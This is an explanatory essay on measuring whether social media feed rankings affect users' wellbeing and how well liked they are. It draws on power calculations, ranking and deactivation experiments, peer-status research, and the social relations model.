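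In 2020, Kokil Jaidka and colleagues compared more than a billion tweets with Gallup surveys of American counties and found that some word-counting methods rated counties as happier when their residents were less satisfied. Much of the error came from a few very common words, including "lol", "love" and "good", which people in different places use in different ways. Models trained to predict wellbeing survey answers from language did much better. But a method that works for counties may still work poorly for individuals, because averaging over thousands of people removes most of the noise. In 2016, Andrew Schwartz and colleagues predicted individual Facebook users' life satisfaction from their posts with a correlation of only about 0.33.

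Even with better language models, the main difficulty in inferring wellbeing from posts is that people write them for an audience. Oscar Kjell and colleagues showed in 2022 that a language model could predict scores on wellbeing scales with correlations of around 0.8, but they had asked people to describe in their own words how satisfied they were. Ordinary posts may not contain that information, and people who only scroll write nothing.

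Phones also record movement, sleep patterns and calls. In the 2014 StudentLife study, Rui Wang and colleagues followed 48 Dartmouth College students for ten weeks and found that those who slept less and had fewer conversations tended to be more depressed. Such data can be useful, but Orianna DeMasi and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that people's moods are fairly stable, so a program can appear to predict mood well when it has only learned how each person usually feels. To be useful in testing a feed, a program has to do better than guessing that everyone feels the way they usually do.

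In all these studies, researchers checked the inference against people's self-reports. An inferred score therefore has the same problems as the questionnaire behind it, including personal scales and shifting standards, and adds errors of its own. Its advantage is that it is available every day for millions of people.

For a recommender, the inference must also meet a stricter standard than the usual correlation. It must track changes in a particular user's wellbeing, even when the feed changes. If a new ranking shows people more cheerful posts, they may write more cheerfully because others do, and a text-based measure would count this as happiness. Detecting this error requires continuing to survey random samples of users under both versions of the feed, to check that the difference in inferred mood matches the difference in their answers.

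## Does changing a feed change people's wellbeing enough to measure?

A feed can change how people feel while they scroll. It is much harder to find out whether the feed changes how well their lives are going, partly because any such effect is likely to be small, and detecting small effects requires many participants.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a platform randomly assigns $n$ people to each of two feeds and later asks everyone about their wellbeing. Even if the feeds have the same effect on wellbeing, the two groups' averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of this chance difference, called its standard error, is $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations (SD). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the feeds have the same effect.

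Researchers also want a good chance of detecting an effect that does exist. This chance is called power, and they usually aim for 80%. Estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true effect, $d$, therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting $d = 2.8\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of people needed in each group:

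$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The last column of the table converts each effect into points on a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale, assuming answers have a standard deviation of 2.

| True effect (SD) | People per group | Points on a 0-to-10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 0.2 |
| 0.06 | 4,356 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 0.04 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs. The bottom two rows matter most for feeds. An effect of 0.06 SD is about what people gained by leaving Facebook for several weeks in 2020, and a new ranking might well do less than that. An effect of 0.02 SD would equal one user in 25 moving up by one point. No user would notice it in their own life, but the total across a billion users would be large.

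Researchers need fewer participants if they survey people before the experiment as well as after it, because they can then account for differences that were already there. If the two sets of answers correlate at $r$, controlling for the first set multiplies the required number of people by $1-r^2$. Krueger and Schkade found a two-week correlation of 0.59 for life satisfaction, which would reduce 39,200 people per group to about 25,600. Over several months the correlation would be lower and the reduction smaller.

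### Experiments on mood

In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Adam Kramer, who had built Facebook's index of happiness from status updates, published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, and they called the effect emotional contagion.

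The experiment caused an outcry because users had not agreed to take part, and the journal later published an expression of concern. The effects were at most 0.02 SD, too small to detect without a sample this large. It is also unclear whether anyone's mood changed, since the researchers measured only the words people used.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people rated their feelings while using X. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension for ten days. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. After that, a language model checked political posts for eight kinds of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence. When a post showed at least four of them, the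 extension moved it far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, the extension added such posts. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. From time to time, a slider appeared among the posts, and participants used it to rate from 0 to 100 how angry or sad, and how calm or excited, they felt.

Moving hostile posts down the feed reduced anger by 5.1 points (95% interval 2.4 to 7.7) and sadness by 3.7 points (0.9 to 6.4). Adding hostile posts raised anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. Feelings towards the other party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), rose by 2.1 degrees with fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 with more. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly.

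This is good evidence that ranking affects mood, measured as people's immediate reactions. In the experiment that moved posts down, the control group saw the slider soon after a hostile post, while the treated group saw it where such a post would have been. The day after the experiment, the researchers surveyed people about their emotions while reading social media that week. They found no significant differences and concluded that the effects were probably short-lived.

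That conclusion may be right, but the final survey was a weak test of it. The experiment that moved posts down had 727 participants. If its two groups were equal in size, the formula gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.21 SD or more, so the survey could easily have missed an effect three times the size of the effect of leaving Facebook. The sliders were more sensitive partly because each person answered them about a dozen times.

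### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured wellbeing itself in a larger and much longer experiment. It tested five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Three had won a competition among research teams, and the organisers chose the other two. The sample was 9,386 American adults who kept a browser extension for at least a week, with 1,300 to 1,450 people for each ranker and about 2,700 in the control group. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the team's server, which reordered them, replaced some or added new ones. The control group's posts passed through the same server unchanged, so everyone had the same delay.

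The team measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how people have felt over the past two weeks. They offered five answers instead of the usual six, leaving out "less than half of the time", so the raw scores are not directly comparable with those of other studies. To test news knowledge, they listed five recent headlines in each survey, some altered to be false, and asked people which events had happened. The user experience index combines answers to four questions about each platform: whether in the past two weeks people had experienced a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Affective polarisation is the gap between how people feel about their own party's supporters and how they feel about the other party's.

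The table shows each ranker's estimated effects in standard deviations.

| Ranker | What it did | Wellbeing | News knowledge | User experience | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.006 | 0.041 | −0.025 | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | 0.003 | −0.028 | −0.016 | −0.042 |
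| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | 0.013 | −0.019 | −0.064 | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.013 | −0.019 | −0.010 | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.016 | −0.089 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

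No ranker had a significant effect on wellbeing or news knowledge. Add News, which was designed to improve news knowledge, had the lowest estimate for that outcome, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the ranker did harm.

The preregistered main analysis pools all five rankers. The intervals in the next table are calculated from the published standard errors. The last column multiplies each standard error by 2.8 to give the smallest effect the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting.

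| Outcome | Pooled effect (SD) | 95% interval | Smallest effect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 | 0.053 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 | 0.129 |
| User experience | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 | 0.034 |
| Polarisation | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 | 0.034 |
| Trust in other people | 0.062 | 0.005 to 0.119 | 0.081 |

The fall in polarisation includes a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap between feelings towards the two parties. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the researchers equate the change with undoing two and a half years of growth. However, the result is fragile. The interval for the 1.5 degrees alone just includes zero, and the team had registered ten primary outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. One strict correction multiplies each p-value (the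 probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect) by ten. After this correction, the fall in polarisation has a p-value of about 0.24, which is far from significant, while the fall in user experience remains significant at about 0.02. The evidence that the new feeds were slightly worse to use is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

Challenging Stereotypes and Add News account for most of the fall in user experience. Both showed people posts from accounts they did not follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts that people may have valued. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary for general readers, adds that the team had no chance to test the rankers on users and improve them first, and that more news about the other side may simply be "a downer". People still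 used the platforms, spending 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The average user on X therefore spent more time with feeds that people rated slightly worse overall, which is one more reason not to treat time as a sign of benefit.

Of the four questions, the one about meaningful connection comes closest to measuring users' relationships with other people. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024), the team's advance registration, listed it as a separate outcome, but the published analysis reports only the combined index, on the grounds that the four questions come from a single instrument. The index could have fallen because people had fewer meaningful connections, learned less, or saw more that upset them. These causes would mean very different things for a feed meant to help its users get on with others.

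### What the null results rule out

The effect on wellbeing was not statistically significant, but this does not show that it was zero. The interval excludes an average gain of more than 0.034 standard deviations (SD) or a loss of more than 0.040 SD. WHO-5 scores typically have an SD of around 20 points on the 100-point scale, so the largest plausible average gain is about 0.7 points. That could mean 7% of users gained 10 points, which is clinically meaningful, and nobody else changed. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that these rankers helped many more than 7% of users that much, unless they also harmed others.

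This rules out a dramatic improvement, but the experiment was far too small to detect or rule out an effect of 0.02 SD. The team had hoped for as many as 12,000 people at the final survey. It received 5,700 responses in the week before the November election and only 3,739 in January. People dropped out at similar rates whichever feed they had, so the losses probably made the results less precise without biasing them much. Even with all five rankers pooled, the standard error was 0.019, so dividing people among the rankers matters less here than it might seem.

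The surveys also measured the effects of less exposure than the experiment's six months suggest. Three of the five rankers started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October. The pre-election survey began on 29 October, so some people answered questions about the previous two weeks after only eight days with a changed Facebook feed. By the January survey, the rankers had been running for three to four months, but fewer people answered. The pooled estimate combines both surveys.

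Phone use limits the result even more, because the extension worked only in the Chrome browser on a computer. Participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms there, while about half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For someone who spends exactly 90 minutes, the rankers affected less than a tenth of that time. If effects grew in proportion to exposure, a gain of 0.034 SD from 8.5 minutes would correspond to 0.36 SD from 90. Nobody knows whether they do, and people often misjudge their screen time, but the calculation shows that this experiment can rule out little about the effects of changing everything a person sees. The extension also could not reorder videos and photos without text, so it left them in place.

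The null result for news knowledge is weaker still. It excludes an average gain of more than 0.066 SD, but not a loss of 0.1, which is about what people lost by leaving Facebook in 2020. One reason is that the quiz had only five headlines per survey, which makes each person's score less reliable. An early plan, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, provided for ten. The headlines also came from the top stories on Google News in an election season, so many people would have heard about them regardless of what their feed showed.

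The effect may also differ between groups. News knowledge fell by 0.147 SD among participants who were not Democrats, while the estimate for Democrats was slightly positive. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers compared several groups on many outcomes, and some such differences will appear by chance, so a new experiment would have to confirm this one.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

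Researchers know more about what happens when people leave a platform. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. Their subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 SD. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised views, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

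Two of the same economists then worked with Meta on a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for one week. Both groups had therefore agreed to leave for a time, which made their expectations of the study more alike. Afterwards, people reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

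Leaving Facebook improved an index of these three feelings by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. In both cases, the estimate was largest for happiness and smallest for anxiety. The Facebook result is solid, but the Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes they had registered. With unequal groups, the $2/n$ in the sample-size formula becomes $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$, and the 13,480 people who completed the Instagram study give 80% power only for effects of about 0.054 SD or more. The study was therefore slightly too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.041 SD.

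An effect of 0.060 SD would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of the index to about the 52nd. It is 22% of the average effect of 0.27 SD that a review of 419 trials found for psychological programmes such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy. For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram had a larger estimated effect of 0.111 SD. This fits public concern about young women on Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

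Smaller experiments have tended to find bigger effects, and one possible reason follows from the sample-size formula. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 140 people by Jeffrey Lambert and colleagues, in which a week off social media improved emotional state by 0.47 SD. With 70 people per group, a simple comparison reaches significance only if the estimated effect is at least 0.33 SD. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, any significant benefit found in a study of that size would be more than five times too large. Researchers and journals prefer to publish significant results, so these exaggerated estimates are more likely to appear in print. A week off all social media may also have a larger effect than leaving one platform.

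In the same 2020 experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, found that leaving Facebook reduced news knowledge by 0.098 SD, about as much as in 2018. For example, those who left were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. But they may also have become better at distinguishing facts from misinformation. They were less likely to believe that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots, and their overall score for this kind of knowledge rose by 0.042 SD, though this was not significant after correction. An index that combined both kinds with knowledge of the candidates' policies showed no significant change, because the losses and gains partly cancelled out. A feed designed to increase its user's knowledge would need to track these kinds of knowledge separately.

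Leaving Facebook also reduced political participation by 0.167 SD, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Leaving either platform had no significant effect on whether people voted, whether they considered the election legitimate, or how polarised they were. Affective polarisation fell by an estimated 0.03 SD or so for both platforms, almost the same as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but the fall was significant only in that experiment. Here it was not significant after correction for the many outcomes tested.

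### Why re-ranking is a different question

People who leave Facebook lose its ranking along with the rest of the service, including photos from relatives, groups, event invitations and adverts. Phone records from the 2020 experiment show that people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but only 9 fewer minutes a day on all their apps combined. People who left Instagram moved virtually all of the time to other apps. The gain in wellbeing therefore comes mostly from replacing one platform with other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube and a web browser, many of which have their own recommenders.

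A better ranking could improve wellbeing by more than 0.060 SD, because leaving a feed can remove the harm it does, but a good feed might also do something useful, such as showing a user that an old friend is in town. A new ranking might also achieve almost nothing if the harm comes from the time people spend or from comparing themselves with friends whose posts they would see under any ranking. One advantage of re-ranking as an experiment is that people often can't tell it is happening. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. People paid to quit Facebook know they have quit, and may report feeling better because they expect to.

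Correlations can't show whether a feed changes wellbeing either. The *World Happiness Report 2026*, an annual report on wellbeing around the world, includes correlations between people's social media use and their wellbeing. If heavy users are less happy, the feed may have made them unhappy, or they may scroll more because they are lonely or out of work. Following the same people over time rules out stable differences between them as the explanation, but not events such as losing a job, which can change both mood and screen time.

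Allcott and colleagues tested whether the usual observational methods, applied to their own participants, would reproduce their experimental results. Comparing different people and comparing the same people at different times both gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Even a perfect estimate of how an hour on Instagram affects people would not show how much of the effect comes from how its posts are ranked. Nearly all of a platform's users get its standard ranking, so there is little to compare it with. Comparing platforms does not help much, because TikTok and WhatsApp differ in far more than their algorithms. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to change it for a random group of users and keep everything else the same.

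Even then, an experiment on a few thousand people would miss some of what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect on polarisation, because less polarised people share less polarising material, and because journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to what the new ranking rewards. The effect on wellbeing could also be larger, but creators might learn to produce posts that score well without benefiting anyone. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for use on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X. It could show how such rankers work as a real product. However, people who choose a prosocial feed will differ from those who don't, so measuring its effect on wellbeing would still require random assignment.

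A large platform could run the decisive experiment far more easily than outside researchers can. About 6% of the Facebook users who saw Meta's invitation in 2020 clicked on it. If the same share answered a single question about their life satisfaction, a platform would have to ask about 1.3 million people to get the 39,200 answers per feed needed to detect an effect of 0.02 SD between two feeds. It would also have to contact people who had stopped using the app, because if the new feed drove away its unhappiest users, the average in an in-app survey would rise even if nobody had become happier.

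## What would it mean for a feed to make its user well liked?

A platform can ask Ana whether its feed has made her happier, but it has to ask the people around her whether they like her more. It also has to decide what to ask, because someone who wants to be liked may want affection, status, respect or just the feeling that others are fond of them. These often go together, but a feed could increase one while reducing another.

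### Being liked, popular and respected

Psychologists who study classrooms distinguish between being liked by classmates and being considered popular by them. Parkhurst and Hopmeyer's *Sociometric Popularity and Peer-Perceived Popularity* compared the two among 727 middle school students. Most of the well-liked students were not considered popular, and most of those considered popular were not especially well liked. Being considered popular was also more closely related to dominance than being liked was.

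Later studies have found that being popular and being liked overlap a good deal. *Exploring the peer status prototypes* cites a correlation of 0.47 between them, and correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 in early adolescence. But if both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means that only about 38% of the most popular sixth of pupils are also in the best-liked sixth. In *Pressured to climb the social ladder*, adolescents who tried to become popular by excluding others or attacking them online tended to be more popular but less liked. A feed that made its user more popular could therefore also make them less liked.

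Adults can also gain status without being liked. In *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013), small groups of strangers agreed on which of 15 items would be most useful to a crew stranded on the Moon, then rated one another. The study distinguished dominance, which means getting one's way through fear, from prestige, which means earning respect through skill or knowledge. Both were correlated with how influential the other members found someone (0.68 for dominance and 0.57 for prestige). But likability had a correlation of 0.73 with prestige and −0.06 with dominance, so a person's influence does not show whether others like them. Even prestige leaves almost half of the variation in liking unexplained.

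### Counting nominations

The oldest way to measure liking is to ask members of a group to name the people they like. In *Defending is a Balancing Act*, pupils named as many classmates as they wanted whom they liked most and liked least. The researchers subtracted the number of "least" nominations each pupil received from the number of "most" nominations, then standardised the result, called social preference, within each class. They measured popularity separately, by asking who was most and least popular.

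Adding the two counts instead of subtracting them gives social impact, which is how much classmates notice a pupil, whether or not they like them. *School Adjustment and Socio-Family Risk as Predictors of Adolescents' Peer Preference* uses both scores to sort pupils into groups. Here are four invented pupils from one class.

| Pupil | Liked most | Liked least | Preference | Impact | Likely group |
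|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 9 | 1 | 8 | 10 | Popular |
| Max | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | Controversial |
| Tom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neglected |
| Ida | 1 | 9 | −8 | 10 | Rejected |

This older scheme confusingly uses "popular" to mean well liked. Max and Tom have the same preference score but very different lives at school. A measure that counted only positive nominations would score Max almost as high as Lena.

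Nominations suit a school class because everyone knows everyone and the group has a clear boundary. A platform has no such boundary, and few users would want to be asked which friends they like least. The platform could more easily ask users to rate a few contacts.

### Splitting a rating into its parts

A single rating mixes facts about two people. If Ben gives Ana 8 out of 10, he may like her particularly, or everyone may like her, or he may give everyone an 8. The social relations model, which David Kenny (2021) developed with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s, separates these possibilities. The usual design is a round robin, in which every member of a group rates every other member. Person $i$'s liking for person $j$ is

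$$y_{ij} = m + p_i + t_j + r_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the group mean. The rater effect $p_i$ is how much $i$ tends to like people in general, and the target effect $t_j$ is how much people in general tend to like $j$. ("Target" means the person being rated, not the outcome a recommender aims at.) The relationship effect $r_{ij}$ is how much more $i$ likes $j$ than the other terms predict. Being well liked means having a high target effect, at least compared with the rest of the group.

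The table shows invented ratings from 0 to 10 in a group of four.

| Rater | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.67 |
| Ben | 6 | – | 7 | 5 | 6.00 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | – | 1 | 3.00 |
| Dev | 8 | 6 | 5 | – | 6.33 |
| Average received | 6.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 | |

Carla has the highest average, but the comparison is unfair. Ana is the most generous rater and Carla the harshest, and nobody rates themselves. Carla therefore benefits from Ana's generosity and escapes her own harshness, while Ana has the opposite problem. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round-robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, give a standard correction for rater effects. Swapping the roles of rater and target gives the version needed here. If $C_j$ is the average rating that $j$ receives, $R_j$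 is the average that $j$ gives, and the group has $n$ members, then

$$t_j = \frac{(n-1)^2}{n(n-2)}C_j + \frac{n-1}{n(n-2)}R_j - \frac{n-1}{n-2}m$$

The group mean is 6. For Ana, the formula gives 1.125 × 6 + 0.375 × 8.67 − 1.5 × 6 = 1. Ben and Carla score 0, and Dev scores −1. Ana is the best liked of the four, although the average rating she received is a point below Carla's. In a group of a hundred, the correction would make little difference, because the ratings each person gave would be a tiny part of the total.

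The model also explains individual ratings. Dev's rating of 8 for Ana is the mean of 6, plus 0 because Dev is an average rater, plus 1 because people tend to like Ana, plus 1 because Dev likes her particularly. That last point may be partly random error. Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM* that separating error from a real relationship effect takes more than one measurement.

In real groups, target effects are small. *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships* describes a study of about 300 people who got to know one another in small laboratory groups. Rater effects accounted for 43% of the variation in liking, relationship effects (including error) for 49%, and target effects for only 8%, compared with 17% in the Moon experiment. Some people are better liked than others, but how much one person likes another depends mostly on who is rating and how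 well the two get on. For many users, finding a few people who suit them might do more good than becoming slightly more likeable to everyone.

Small target effects also make the measure noisy. If they account for 8% of the variance in ratings, one contact's rating has a reliability of about 0.08 as a measure of how well liked someone is. Averaging five ratings raises the reliability to 0.30 and averaging thirty raises it to 0.72, by the formula used earlier for mood ratings. If each rater also rates other people, the platform can correct for generous and harsh raters, which raises the reliability of the two averages to roughly 0.44 and 0.83.

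### Do people know whether they are liked?

Users' own estimates of how well liked they are would be poor evidence, although they would be much easier to collect. In the same laboratory groups, people also guessed how much each of the others liked them. Just over half of the variation in these guesses came from the person guessing, since some people generally expect to be liked more than others do. Only 4% depended on whose feelings they were guessing.

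People also tend to underestimate how much others like them, an error that *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (Boothby, Cooney and colleagues, 2018) named the liking gap. In the paper's first study, pairs of strangers talked for five minutes, then separately rated how much they liked their partner and how much they thought their partner liked them. Across all participants, the average liking given must equal the average liking received, so any difference between the two average ratings is an error.

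| Who talked | Scale | Liked partner | Thought partner liked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, five minutes | 1 to 7 | 5.82 | 5.17 |
| The shyest third of them | 1 to 7 | 6.16 | 5.02 |
| Strangers in the longest conversations of another study | 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.58 |
| People at British workshops on talking to strangers (rating how interesting, not how likeable) | 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 3.61 |

Two research assistants could predict how much people liked their partners from visible signs in videos of the first conversations, but the partners' own guesses did not reliably follow those signs. In a second study of 84 people, participants thought their partners' impressions of them were more negative than their own impressions of their partners. This difference accounted statistically for about a quarter of the gap between how much people were liked and how much they thought they were liked.

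The researchers also followed 102 first-year students at Yale who shared living quarters. From September to February, the students underestimated how much their suite mates liked them, but by May they no longer did. They may have known one another better by then, or talked about whether to live together again. A chance to win $100 for accurate guesses made no difference, which suggests people were not just being modest. The samples were small and drawn mostly from elite American universities, and the researchers did not preregister the analyses. But Sprecher found the same gap in 2025 across a compiled set of getting-acquainted studies, according to Psych Safety's summary.

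A feed could make people feel better liked without changing what anyone thinks of them, by making real signs of affection easier to notice. That could be worthwhile, since they would have a more accurate idea of how much others like them. But a platform should count this as an improvement in their wellbeing, not in how well liked they are.

### What likes, followers and replies measure

Platforms already record likes, followers and replies, and many users judge themselves by these counts. Most of the students interviewed for *University students' views on the impact of Instagram on mental wellbeing* assumed that likes and comments represented friendship, and that people with many likes or followers had more friends.

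The number of likes someone receives depends heavily on how many people see their posts. Suppose 40 people see Ana's photo and 12 of them like it, while 1,000 people see Ben's and 30 like it. Ben gets more likes, but Ana's viewers are ten times as likely to give one. *The Long-Term Benefits of Positive Self-Presentation via Profile Pictures* describes a "Like paradox", in which people feel that their friends receive more likes than they do because the friends have more contacts to give them. The feed's ranking also determines who sees each post, so a rise in likes may only reflect a change in the ranking.

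Dividing likes by views would only partly help, because a feed shows posts to the people it predicts will respond. A platform could get a fairer figure by occasionally showing posts to randomly chosen contacts. It could also use the social relations model to correct for people who like nearly everything they see. But it would still be measuring the appeal of a person's posts rather than how well liked the person is.

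Likes also don't measure dislike. They correspond to the "liked most" column in the classroom table, where Max looks nearly as well liked as Lena. Replies are closer to social impact, since people often reply to voice objections, as Epstein and colleagues found on X. Follower counts seem closer to popularity or prestige than to liking. *Are social media use and popularity in the peer group linked* (Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 studies with 7,776 adolescents in total and found a small to medium association between social media activity and popularity. The association doesn't show whether classmates liked the active users more, or whether posting made anyone popular.

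Experiments show that likes affect how people feel. For *The Role of Likes* (2023), researchers in Germany had people post for a week on a small social network with six other users, who were actually bots. Some participants received 24 likes over the week, and others received only one, on their first post. Those who received one like reported more negative emotions and lower self-esteem, while those who received 24 felt more connected and less lonely. *How Can Adolescents Benefit from the Use of Social Networks?* similarly found that adolescents felt more socially desirable after receiving likes and less so after receiving none.

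As with Ana's imaginary bot admirers, nobody came to like the participants more, but a platform that measured this by likes received would record a success.

The good feeling from getting likes may also fade. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* describes evidence that mood follows a running average of surprises, improving when people get more likes than they expected and worsening when they get fewer. If so, someone who always gets 24 likes will come to expect 24, and will feel rejected when they get 15 in an ordinary week.

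### Three ways a feed could act

A feed could make its user more likeable by showing them things that influence how they treat other people. Likeability depends partly on behaviour. Kenny cites a 2017 study by Karen Huang and colleagues in which speed daters who asked more questions were better liked by their partners. In *Self-focused attention and safety behaviours maintain social anxiety in adolescents*, adolescents held some conversations while concentrating on themselves and using habits meant to hide their anxiety, and others while doing neither. Their partners found them more likeable when they did neither. The effect was only just statistically significant, and there were only 11 conversation partners.

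*Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017), an experiment on Facebook, suggests that ranking can change how people write. It compared comment sections that showed the newest comments first with sections ranked by the reactions comments had received. Ranking by reactions raised the predicted quality of the comments people saw from 0.20 to 0.45, and the comments they wrote in response were 50% more likely to be of high quality. The comments people saw improved partly because this ranking moved down comments that only tagged a friend. Those comments may strengthen a friendship more than a well-argued paragraph would, even though they are useless to strangers.

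These studies separately examine how a feed affects the way people write and how people's behavior affects how much others like them. An experiment would have to include both steps to show that a feed makes its user better liked. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not include both, because it asked users about their connections with other people but not how those people felt about them.

A feed chooses who sees its user's posts, and can give the user a larger audience or one that knows them better. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) proposes ranking LinkedIn's and Instagram's feeds partly by how much a viewer's response would encourage the person who posted. A first comment may matter a great deal to a newcomer and hardly at all to a celebrity, so the method estimates the effect of feedback on different people. But it measures the benefit by the poster's own engagement, that is, whether they post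 more, on the assumption that people keep posting if they find the platform valuable.

LinkedIn tested something similar by moving attention from members who already received many likes and comments to members who received few. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) reports that members became 0.3% more likely to post and 1% more likely to like other people's posts, but neither result was significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09 for both). *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) compared similar Reddit posts with and without positive feedback and found that the effects of feedback depended on its type and on who received it. None of these studies measured whether anyone liked the recipients more.

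Relationship effects are much larger than target effects, so the most promising approach may be for the feed to suggest contacts Ana would get on with. Chance meetings can lead to friendship. In 2008, Mitja Back and colleagues reported that psychology students who had sat next to each other in randomly assigned seats at an introductory session were closer friends a year later. In *Political coherence and certainty as drivers of interpersonal liking*, about 5,000 people answered five questions and then met in pairs. They liked each other more when their views were similar. Matching users by their politics would therefore be an easy way to produce liking, though it could leave them knowing only people who agree with them.

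Large field experiments have varied contact suggestions, but their aim was not to learn whether the suggestions made people better liked. In 2022, Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues published an analysis of experiments in which LinkedIn varied its suggestions for more than 20 million members. The suggestions changed who connected with whom, and fairly weak ties helped people change jobs more than strong ones did. This shows that an algorithm can reshape people's networks on a large scale, but a contact who is useful to someone does not necessarily like them.

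### Testing a feed on people who affect one another

An ordinary A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a feed and assumes that each user's outcome depends only on their own version. This assumption fails when the outcome is how well liked a user is, because that depends on how other people respond to the user, and those people may have the other version.

Suppose everyone receives 10 likes a week, and a new ranking gives each user in the test group two extra likes by taking attention from the control group. The test group then averages 12 and the control group 8. The test shows a gain of 4, but if the platform gives the new ranking to everyone, the average returns to 10. The test could also miss a real improvement if the new feed made people kinder to everyone they met online, because both groups would benefit equally.

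LinkedIn's solution is to randomise small clusters, each made up of one member (the "ego") and that member's contacts (the "alters"). LinkedIn changes the feed for all the alters in a cluster, then compares egos whose contacts had different versions. This works well for testing a change in who sees Ana's posts, because her contacts are the ones who see them. To test a change in what Ana sees, the platform would give her the new feed, keep her contacts on the old one, and ask them how much they like her. Clusters do not remove the problem completely, because networks overlap and effects can spread to contacts of contacts. They also leave fewer units to compare, so small effects are harder to detect.

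The measure's low reliability makes this worse. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes 1,568 users per group if the measure has no error. If five contacts rate each user, which gives a reliability of 0.30, it takes about 5,200 users and 26,000 ratings per group. With one contact per user, it takes about 20,000 users but only 20,000 ratings. A platform comparing two feeds should therefore survey few contacts about each of many users. Measuring how well liked a particular user is requires asking many people about that user, which is much more intrusive.

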